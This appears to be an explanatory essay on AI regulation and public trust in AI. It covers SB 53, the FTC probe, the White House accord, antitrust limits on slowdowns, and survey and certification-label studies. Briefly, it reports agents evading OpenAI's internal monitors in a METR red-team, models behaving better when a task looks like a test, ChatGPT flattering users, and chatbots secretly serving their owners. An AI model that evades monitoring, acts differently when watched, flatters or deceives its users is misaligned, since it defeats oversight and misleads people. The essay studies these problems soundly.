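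California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and it bans misleading statements about how well a developer follows its framework.

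SB 53 lets each developer decide, in its own framework, how much risk is too much. The law binds the developer to that framework, but the developer can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the EU could fine a developer with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected penalty is at most $50,000 for one violation under California's law and $30 million under the EU's. By the deterrence condition, California's fine alone wouldn't deter a self-interested developer from a violation that saved it more than $50,000.

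New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law, but a federal court or Congress could override one.

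These laws give the woman asking about ibuprofen for her back little reason to trust the answer. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The EU's systemic risks are similarly large. A developer could comply with all three laws and still sell a chatbot that is often wrong about drug interactions. The laws do give her some reason to think that the model won't help somebody build a biological weapon, which matters to her too.

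### Existing powers and contracts

Consumer protection law is closer to her problem. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, so it did not need an AI law to start investigating AI developers. News of its inquiry came on 30 September 2026, a day after the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The inquiry could therefore address how far METR's findings deserve trust, as well as the developers' own claims.

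In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes the subpoenas as part of a probe launched that summer. Each subpoena ran to 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received such demands but didn't name them.

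The FTC's power over deception gives some voluntary promises legal force. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous medical advice and it doesn't, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive, even though no law required the tests. But a developer that announces it will stop testing hasn't deceived anyone. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually has to obtain an order and can then seek fines if the company disobeys. Still, an investigation can hurt a company before it ends. Curi reports that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned that the investigation it faced could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

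Anthropic also told investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government. If the company is right, the inquiry is a weaker safeguard than it looks. A regulator that chooses its targets for political reasons does little to deter the companies it favours, and its choices are less reliable evidence of which companies' products are unsafe.

The woman also has a contract with the developer, since she accepted its terms of use, but these mostly protect the developer. OpenAI, for example, has warned users in its consumer terms not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice, and has capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid over the previous year. Some countries' consumer laws override such caps. A hospital that buys access for thousands of staff can negotiate better terms, which the developer can't drop without the hospital's agreement.

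### The White House accord

The accord that the companies signed on 29 September is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. When Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson announced the accord, Johnson called the commitments voluntary and Trump called them "morally binding", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Trump expected the companies to police each other.

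The accord allows that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

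The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The six companies then agreed to form internal safety teams, hire their external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. The controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

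Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract before any auditing has begun. Unless someone else appoints and pays the auditors, they will also depend on the companies they audit for work, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. So far, the accord shows that six companies want to be seen accepting audits. It will also provide evidence about their models if the auditors get proper access and publish their findings.

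### Promises a company can withdraw

Anthropic's safety policy is an example of a promise that its maker could withdraw. In 2023 the company committed not to train or release models above certain capability levels without suitable safeguards, even if that meant pausing. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one developer stopped while less careful rivals carried on, the world might be no safer. That may well be true, but the rivals already existed in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard. Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, so people who had trusted the company because of it could at least reconsider.

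On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports its main charge, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including some from people who want AI to develop faster. The signatures show that many people share the criticism, but they don't add evidence that Anthropic's models are less safe than other developers' models. Anthropic could accept the description of its strategy and still argue that frontier AI development is safer with its participation.

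Twelve days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its capabilities research.

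Outsiders can check some of these promises much more easily than others. If Anthropic released a frontier model next week, everybody would know, but almost nobody outside the company could tell whether it had started a training run early or whether a researcher had used a new model on day 10. Under the EU's two-week notification rule, the Commission might learn that a large run was coming, but it needn't tell the public. The delay may also matter less than it sounds. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Even so, a company that voluntarily delays a valuable product has given better evidence of its intentions than one that only publishes principles.

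OpenAI has made similar gestures. The day before the White House meeting it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, NPR reports. Users could see that the model hadn't arrived, but they had only OpenAI's word for the reason. On 30 November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

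perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*],

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*th word that actually came next and *N* is the number of words. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model scores lower. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.)

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Two models can predict text equally well even if one has had months of extra training in using tools and breaking into computers. A cap on perplexity would leave that training unlimited and encourage developers to do more of it. OpenAI's limits are still a proposal, so there is no commitment yet that anyone could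 check.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models is at an equally early stage. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the code puts human control above capability and finishing a task. The code requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to apply a revised version from 2027. Outsiders will be able to test some of this on released models, for instance by giving a model a task it can finish only by breaking a rule. But a model may behave better when a task looks like a test than it would in ordinary use.

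The most detailed outside evidence concerns OpenAI's monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors. When the work began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. OpenAI's willingness to let critics in is reassuring, but the findings about its monitoring are much less so. The review also depended on OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI doesn't have to invite outside researchers again.

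### Why rivals can't easily agree to slow down

Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge suggests a joint pause by all developers as the obvious remedy. Suppose a pause costs a developer $5 billion if it acts alone, because its customers go elsewhere, but only $1 billion if everyone pauses. A developer that values the extra safety at $2 billion would join a joint pause but would not pause alone.

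American antitrust law makes such a deal risky, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Good motives may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders, by publicly supporting a slowdown, made an illegal agreement. The subscribers may well lose, since people can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even conversations about the pace of AI development.

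Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because an exemption for safety could also shelter an agreement to keep prices up. Joint promises about audits are probably easier to defend than joint promises about speed, since hiring an auditor doesn't reduce what a company sells. OpenAI's proposed limits are closer to the second, riskier kind. A statute that limited every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

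### Competence and alignment, twice over

The rules and promises so far concern developers, but the woman with the sore back is talking to a chatbot. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue that a user needs to know whether both the assistant and its developer are competent and aligned with her values and interests. They all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, which build such assistants.

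The answers can differ, as when she asks an assistant to book her a hotel:

| | Failure of competence | Failure of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It books the wrong dates | It books the cheapest room although she asked for a quiet one |
| Developer | It doesn't know how to test bookings properly | It favours hotels that pay it |

If the developer favours hotels that pay, the assistant may work exactly as designed, so testing it against its specification would reveal nothing wrong. A well-meaning developer, by contrast, might train a medical assistant on a web forum where amateurs swap advice, and the assistant would sound convincing but be unsafe. Manzini and colleagues classify this as accidental misalignment, because the assistant departs from what its developer wanted.

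Manzini and colleagues hold that an assistant is trustworthy if it is both capable and aligned, and that this requires a developer with the competence, motives and commitments to make it so. The requirement about motives seems too strong. A developer that cared only about money might still build an aligned assistant if the law made taking hidden payments ruinous, much as fear of penalties could make the heart monitor's maker report its tests honestly. Manzini and colleagues come close to accepting this elsewhere, when they say that people who can't judge the motives of those they depend on should look for external assurances such as laws and certificates. That is roughly systemic trust, although the paper calls it "confidence".

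They want evidence at three levels. The first is design, where developers should test how people use an assistant as well as what the model can do. These tests aren't enough alone, because surprising behaviour may appear only once millions of people use a product, and because the developer could misuse private information that users hand over. The second is the developer's own practices, such as published risk frameworks and internal teams that test models independently of the people who build them. Commercial pressure can weaken these practices, and no single company can deal with effects on society as a whole. The third is outside governance by regulators, auditors and courts.

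Chatbot users mostly lack evidence at the third level. The accord's internal teams and board committees belong to the second level, and its auditors will belong to the third only if they are really independent. Manzini and colleagues mention the criticism that companies gain reputation as soon as they sign up to ethical commitments but often suffer little for breaking them. They also warn about products with many makers. If a travel company builds the hotel assistant on another company's model, the model's developer can say it never foresaw this use, and the travel company can say it couldn't inspect the model.

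The paper leaves open how much testing is enough and whose values should count when a user wants something harmful. But it accepts that good evidence can largely replace trust in a developer, provided someone explains it to the public. A 200-page safety report doesn't explain the evidence in a way that helps someone who wants to know about ibuprofen.

### A service that sounds like a friend

A chatbot's kind way of talking also gives its users misleading evidence. Schneier argues that people tend to assume things are the same inside as they appear on the surface. This mostly works with people, and a tax office is easy to recognize as an institution. But a chatbot talks like a person while running on a company's systems. When it recommends a hotel, it could be a "double agent" that seems to work for the user but secretly works for its owner as well. Its friendly manner makes a hidden payment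 harder to suspect, and the more it knows about a user, the more useful that user is to whoever pays.

Schneier stresses that the human-like manner is a design choice, since a company could make its assistant feel more like a search engine. Laws that make chatbots disclose that they are AI don't remove the problem, because a user can know she is talking to software and still feel that it is on her side. Manzini and colleagues cite research in which people formed emotional bonds with companion chatbots they knew were machines.

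Thinking of a chatbot as a friend can take the place of beliefs about safeguards. When OpenAI began to test advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, it promised that they would not influence the answers. A user who sees ChatGPT as a friend may never ask who checks that promise and what happens if OpenAI breaks it, as someone with systemic trust would.

Nicholas Carroll, in *Artificial Goodwill and Human Vulnerability*, thinks that real goodwill in AI would make things worse. Carroll starts from Baier's view that trust is reliance plus goodwill, and allows that future AI might have goodwill in some sense, such as friendly feelings or a readiness to treat our dependence on it as a reason to act. But even a firm disposition sometimes fails. If a robot nanny that cared about a child stopped caring and neglected it, the nanny would have betrayed the family, which is a harm beyond the neglect itself.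 A nanny that was merely reliable, as a bookshelf is, could only malfunction. Carroll concludes that since we can choose what to build, we should build the merely reliable kind.

The argument depends on the two nannies failing about equally often. They might not, because nobody can write down everything that looking after a child requires. A nanny that cared might cope better with whatever the instructions left out, and parents could reasonably accept a small risk of betrayal in exchange for fewer accidents. Carroll's proposal also doesn't rule out betrayal by the manufacturer.

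The best objection to Schneier is that a friendly manner can help people without deceiving them. Manzini and colleagues give the example of an AI tutor whose warmth makes a child more willing to practise calculus, without misleading the child about what the tutor can do or whose side it is on. Nurses are trained to be reassuring, and patients don't usually think this deceptive. The woman with high blood pressure may also describe her symptoms more fully to a chatbot that seems patient, and so get a better answer.

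The objection is partly right, but a nurse with a warm manner also has professional duties to the patient. Schneier wants a similar duty for AI, modelled on the legal duty of doctors and lawyers to act in their clients' interests. Without one, commercial pressure can influence how an AI expresses warmth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and said it had given too much weight to their short-term feedback. An AI tutor trained on what keeps children coming back might likewise praise wrong answers, and the child would like it more. Parents could check what the child had learned by setting a calculus problem to solve without the tutor.

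## What surveys and experiments show about why people trust AI

Knowles and Richards predicted that the public distrusts AI because it knows that good rules and enforcement are missing. If they are right, people who think the safeguards are adequate should trust AI more than people who don't, and learning about a new safeguard should raise their trust. A survey can show whether confidence in safeguards and trust in AI are correlated, but showing that one causes the other takes an experiment, because trusting people may think well of both regulators and AI.

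### What goes with trust in surveys

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the 2025 edition of their study of trust in AI. About 46% were willing to trust AI systems, 70% thought AI needed regulation, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. In the 2023 edition, 61% of people were wary of trusting AI and 73% were concerned about its risks, according to ETHOS's *AI in Government* (2025). Respondents that year had the least confidence in governments to develop, use and govern AI.

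The 2023 edition also included a statistical model of what predicts trust. The strongest predictor, ahead of perceived benefits, perceived risks and knowledge of AI, combined the belief that current laws and safeguards make AI safe with confidence in the organisations that develop, use and govern it. This result fits the prediction, but people could score high on this predictor because they think the inspectors do a good job or just because they like their government.

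A smaller American survey helps to separate these. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers that 1,099 adults gave in mid-2023. One question asked how far people trusted governments. Two more asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI development and to enforce the rules effectively. They averaged the three answers into an index, which correlated with trust in AI at 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Answers to the question about trusting governments correlated much more strongly on their own, at 0.62.

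The published figures also allow a rough estimate for the two questions about regulatory power. Since the index is an average of three answers, its covariance with trust in AI is the average of theirs. With trust in AI measured in standard deviations, the two questions about power together contribute

3 × 0.39 × 1.56 − 0.62 × 1.77 = 0.73,

where 1.56 and 1.77 are the standard deviations of the index and of the question about trusting governments. The sum of the two answers about power has a standard deviation of about 3.8, so its correlation with trust in AI is 0.73 / 3.8, or about 0.19. Americans who trusted governments tended to trust AI, but those who thought governments could regulate it trusted it only slightly more than other people did. How often people encountered AI, or news about it, was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.49.

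This result counts against the idea that trust in AI rests on beliefs about safeguards, but doesn't refute it. Someone can believe that the US government has the power to control AI companies and also see that it hasn't used that power. The 0.62 may also be too high, because both sets of questions ask how much people "trust" something, and some people give high ratings to whatever they are asked about.

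Bullock and colleagues mainly studied support for regulation. With demographics and the other kinds of trust held constant, people whose trust in government was one standard deviation higher were 0.23 standard deviations more willing to slow AI development. People whose trust in AI itself was one standard deviation higher were 0.37 standard deviations less willing. The questions were about slowing or banning AI, not inspecting it, so the results don't show that people who trust AI oppose safeguards. A person could trust triage software because a regulator tests it and see no reason to slow AI development. Bullock and colleagues also say that their data can't show what causes what.

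### Trust in which institution?

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) uses provisional data from the World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 countries whether AI is good or bad for humanity. About 57% of those who chose one or the other said good. The best predictor of their answer was whether they thought science and technology make the world better. It was among the ten strongest predictors in every country at least some of the time, and no other question came close.

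People with more confidence in social media, or more trust in other people generally, were more likely to view AI favourably. After controlling for the other factors in the model, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots could be associated with a slightly less favourable view. Yet in 20 of the 24 countries, which Flanders and Nungsari analysed in two groups, people who thought their institutions were competent and honest tended to view AI more favourably.

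Flanders and Nungsari describe two ways such a mixture could arise. Some people may welcome AI because they expect capable institutions to govern it, while others may welcome it because they think their institutions are corrupt or useless and hope a machine will do better. A patient who has waited months because of a hospital's favouritism might prefer a queue sorted by software. Her trust would not come from the hospital's oversight, and learning more about that oversight might even reduce it.

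The survey can't show how many people take either route, because it had no question about whether they wanted AI to replace anything. But when Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values, the group most favourable to AI (62%) had rather weak confidence in institutions. A group of active citizens who trusted institutions was slightly less favourable (56%). These gaps are small, since more than 99% of the variation was within groups. The analysis was also exploratory, and people who think AI is good for humanity may not trust it with a specific task such as a chest scan.

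In these results, trust in AI also does not appear to grow with a country's wealth and regulatory institutions. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, about 66% of those with an opinion were favourable, compared with 61% in a group of ten mostly richer countries that includes Japan, Sweden and the United States. Part of the gap may come from differences in who had an opinion, particularly in Egypt and Indonesia.

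National averages don't show how a particular person decides whether to use AI, which is one reason to look at cases such as the small Moroccan farms that Attoungbre and Fritzsche studied. Suppose a company offers a farmer there a device that decides when to irrigate. If he has never dealt with a certifier or a product liability court, he can hardly base his trust on them. He might instead ask a neighbour who has used the device for a season. Zucker calls trust of this kind process-based. A case study can show such differences in how people come to trust, but not how common they are.

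### Experiments with labels

In an experiment, researchers can add a safeguard and see whether trust changes. Most often they use a label stating that somebody has checked the system.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 Swiss adults for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison) and rated both from 0 to 100. Participants then learned about a real label, the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label, and rated the same two systems again as if both had earned it.

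| Rating | Before the label | With the label | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 |

These rises are all very unlikely to be due to chance. Scharowski and colleagues call them small to medium, with standardised effects between 0.27 and 0.51. Those figures match the average rise divided by the standard deviation of people's individual changes (9.12 / 17.92 = 0.51). If the rise is divided by the spread of the original ratings instead, the largest effect is 0.30. The kind of task affected trust more than the label did. Even with the label, people trusted high-stakes AI less than they had trusted low-stakes AI without it.

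The main weakness is that no comparison group rated the systems twice without hearing about a label. Participants had just spent several minutes answering questions about the label's merits, and some may have raised their ratings because they thought they were expected to. A group that read about something else between the two ratings would show how much of the 9-point increase was not due to the label.

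Other experiments have found smaller effects. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, report that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. That makes sense, because people have little reason to rely on an endorsement from an institution they don't know. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign participants to trust the institution, so those who did may have differed in other ways that made them more receptive. Participants most wanted the AI system to be verified, but they understood seals about verification least.

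*Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness* (Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, 2023) reports two survey experiments on whether a government can convince citizens that a particular AI project is trustworthy. Telling people about a project's ethical safeguards did little to raise their trust. Their existing views on government, AI and privacy mattered more.

A null result of this kind has at least two explanations, with different implications for systemic trust. People may not care about safeguards, or they may have already assumed that a government would check its own software and so learned nothing new from the announcement. The patient in the waiting room who thinks "they must test these things" won't trust the triage software more on hearing that they do. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to tell some participants that a safeguard they took for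 granted doesn't exist. If their trust then fell, it had depended on the safeguard.

The most recent of these experiments gives some support to the idea that people make assumptions about what they aren't told. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some had a red, yellow or green label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and others had no label. People trusted products with higher ratings more, were more willing to use them and would pay more for them. Products without a label scored about the same as those with a yellow one.

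If that holds for real products, buyers will treat an unlabelled product as if it had a moderately good rating. A developer whose software would earn a red label then has good reason to avoid a voluntary scheme. An ordinary certificate, which a product either has or lacks, has the same problem, because buyers can't tell whether an uncertified product failed or never applied. Pfeuffer also cites survey evidence that people often assume, without good grounds, that safeguards are already in place for AI in health care and recruitment.

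Advertising slogans made no difference to trust in Pfeuffer's experiment. People who knew more about AI reacted more strongly to the labels, trusting products with green labels more and those with red labels less. The statistical evidence that the label affected trust is overwhelming, with a Bayes factor (how much better the data fit an effect than no effect) of about 10²³². The effect could still be modest, because a Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. An effect was also to be expected, since each participant saw 16 products in a row just after reading what the colours meant, and had little else to judge them by.

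Neither Pfeuffer nor Scharowski and colleagues varied who enforces the standard or what happens to a company that breaks it, so their results are evidence only about signs of safeguards. They can't show whether people would trust a hospital's software more if patients could sue its developer more easily, which is closer to the question of systemic trust.

### What people say when asked

Interviews help explain how people interpret a label, though they can't measure the size of its effect. Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, showed 18 heart patients mock-up fact labels for two AI tools. One tool, a smartwatch app that looks for an irregular heartbeat, was labelled as cleared by the FDA. The other, which predicts low blood pressure during surgery, was labelled as not authorised by the FDA. Nine patients said that regulatory status raised or lowered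 their trust. One said the missing approval had "taken a lot of the wind out of my sails".

The two tools also differed in their purpose and in how many people had tested them (400,000 for the app and 1,000 for the other), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of FDA approval. More worryingly, some patients seemed to stop asking questions once they saw that a tool was approved. Yoo and colleagues warn that people may take approval to mean that a device has no risks, or that its developer trained it on data from people like them.

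Accuracy figures can also mislead patients. The label for the watch app gave its accuracy as 84% because 84 out of 100 of its predictions of an irregular heartbeat were correct. One patient said she probably wouldn't trust anything below 75%, a threshold this app meets. But an app could score 84% on this measure and still miss most cases. If 100 wearers had the condition and the app raised 50 alarms, 42 of them correct, it would miss 58 of the 100. The label included the other figures behind a "read more" button.

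*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study about AI labels, separates trust in AI from trust in the label. Many interviewees liked the idea of a central authority that issues labels, and its credibility was among the main things their trust depended on. Some were sceptical of regulation altogether. One developer said trust wasn't a problem for them because they chose the model themselves, but labels matter most to people who don't get to choose.

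The 80 interviews in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* concerned software that infers a person's mental state from phones and wearable devices. The interviewees were adolescents, their caregivers, clinicians and developers. Twenty-two of them said that they would trust the output if it agreed with other sources they trusted, such as their own doctor. Nineteen mentioned evidence of accuracy and proper validation, and 17 wanted the output to fit their own beliefs or experience. (These are counts of who raised a subject, so they don't show how much weight anyone gave it.)

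Checking a new tool against what one already knows is sensible up to a point. A teenager who feels fine has some reason to doubt software that classifies her as depressed. But people who trust a tool only when its results match their beliefs will trust it least when they could learn something from it. They will also be slow to notice its errors when they hold the same mistaken beliefs.

### What a trust score measures

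All of these studies record what people say about trust, and most ask about imaginary products. In Scharowski and colleagues' survey, a participant who raised a rating from 50 to 60 risked nothing by doing so. Most of the philosophers describe trust as involving vulnerability to harm, and an imaginary product can't harm the participants.

Scharowski's dissertation, which includes the label study, distinguishes trust as an attitude from reliance as behaviour. A person can have one without the other. A radiologist may distrust triage software and still follow its order because the hospital requires it, and another may trust the software but open every scan herself out of habit. Researchers who counted how often each radiologist followed the queue would conclude that the first trusts the software and the second doesn't, while researchers who used a questionnaire would conclude the opposite.

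Many questionnaires also put trust and distrust at opposite ends of one scale, so a low score could mean either suspicion or no opinion. Scharowski argues for measuring them separately. A patient who has never heard of the triage software neither trusts nor distrusts it, while one who believes the hospital uses it to save money on radiologists has a reason to be wary. A new certificate might persuade the first patient but not the second, who thinks the hospital has the wrong aims. Averaging over both kinds of patient would show a small effect and hide this difference.

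Asking people only how much they trust an AI can't show whether their trust is systemic, because it leaves out their reasons. Two people may each give a chatbot 80 out of 100, one because she knows that an outside auditor tests it and the other because it is always friendly. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to ask what they think would happen if the audits stopped, or tell them that the audits had stopped and see whose score falls.

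### More trust or better trust

A label can raise trust without making anyone better off. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how well a system performs, so that a user relies on a good system more than a bad one, and on neither more than its performance justifies. In the studies by Scharowski and colleagues and by Pfeuffer, the labels weren't attached to real systems, so there was no actual performance for the extra trust to match.

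Take two invented diagnostic tools, one that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 50% of the time. Doctors who ignore the tools are right 70% of the time. To keep things simple, assume that they can't tell which of a tool's answers are wrong, and that they are as good on the cases where they ignore it as on any others. If *r* is the share of cases in which they follow a tool that is right with probability *q*, they make the right decision with probability

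*rq* + (1 − *r*) × 0.70.

| Labelling | Doctors follow the good tool | Doctors follow the bad tool | Right decisions, good tool | Right decisions, bad tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 60% | 60% | 76% | 58% |
| Both tools labelled | 75% | 75% | 77.5% | 55% |
| Only the good tool labelled | 75% | 40% | 77.5% | 62% |

Putting the label on both tools raises reliance by 15 percentage points, but if doctors use the two tools equally often, the share of right decisions falls from 67% to about 66%. Researchers who measured only trust would miss this drop and call the label a success. Labelling only the good tool raises the share of right decisions to almost 70%, even though doctors then follow the tools slightly less often overall (57.5% of the time instead of 60%).

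An experiment could measure whether a label does harm by having participants work with a good or a bad system, with or without the label, on tasks that have right answers. If the label made people follow the bad system as readily as the good one, it would be doing harm. If people soon noticed the bad system's mistakes despite the label, the harm would be limited to the first few cases. In tasks like triage, where a mistake may never come to light, they might not notice at all.

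OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarises a study, probably *Certified But Imperfect* (2026) by Wischnewski and three colleagues, in which certification gave people high expectations of a system. When a certified system then performed badly, it therefore lost more trust than an uncertified one did. This would be encouraging if it holds up, since it means that people don't go on believing a certificate after seeing the system perform badly. It also gives honest certifiers a reason to worry about lax ones, because a few bad products with a mark could make the mark worthless for everyone.

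A different experiment could test whether people respond to the checking behind a label or only to the label itself. Researchers would tell one group that a certifier passes 20% of inadequate systems and another group that it passes 60%. If participants' systemic trust is well-founded, the 20% group should be clearly more confident in the certified products. If both groups gave the same ratings, the label would be affecting trust regardless of how strict the checks are, much as an attractive screen design does.

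### The case for healthy distrust

Much of this research treats low trust as a problem to solve. *Healthy Distrust in AI Systems* (2025), by Benjamin Paaßen and three colleagues, argues that distrust is sometimes the right response and that people may need it before they can trust meaningfully. Their main reason is that an AI system can work well while the organisation using it works against the person it affects, and no improvement in the system's design should reassure that person.

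Suppose an employer uses software to predict which of its staff are likely to resign. The software is accurate, an auditor has certified it, and it treats men and women alike. The employer uses the scores to refuse pay rises to people who are unlikely to leave. An employee who learns this should believe the certificate and still distrust the way her employer uses the software. In a survey, she would count as someone with low trust in AI, but a campaign to explain the certificate would not address her objection to how the scores are used.

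Researchers usually measure calibration by comparing trust with performance, which doesn't capture her case because the software performs very well. She would need to ask what the system is good at and for whom, the same question that came up with YouTube's recommendations.

Distrust can do harm too. A patient who refuses an AI-assisted scan because she suspects the hospital's motives may go without a diagnosis, and her suspicion may be wrong. People whom institutions have treated badly have good reason to be suspicious, and they often have the most to lose from staying away. Distrusting well also takes time and knowledge, which systemic trust was supposed to save. Paaßen and colleagues use "distrust" to mean a careful and justified stance, not a general dislike of AI, but the two may feel much the same to the person who holds them.

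One way to tell them apart is to see what changes a person's mind. Healthy distrust should fade if the employer stopped using the scores in pay decisions and let staff representatives check that it had, but not if the employer only published a clearer explanation of how the software works. An experiment could give each message to a different group of employees. A company that measured success only by the rise in trust might well choose the explanation, which is cheaper.
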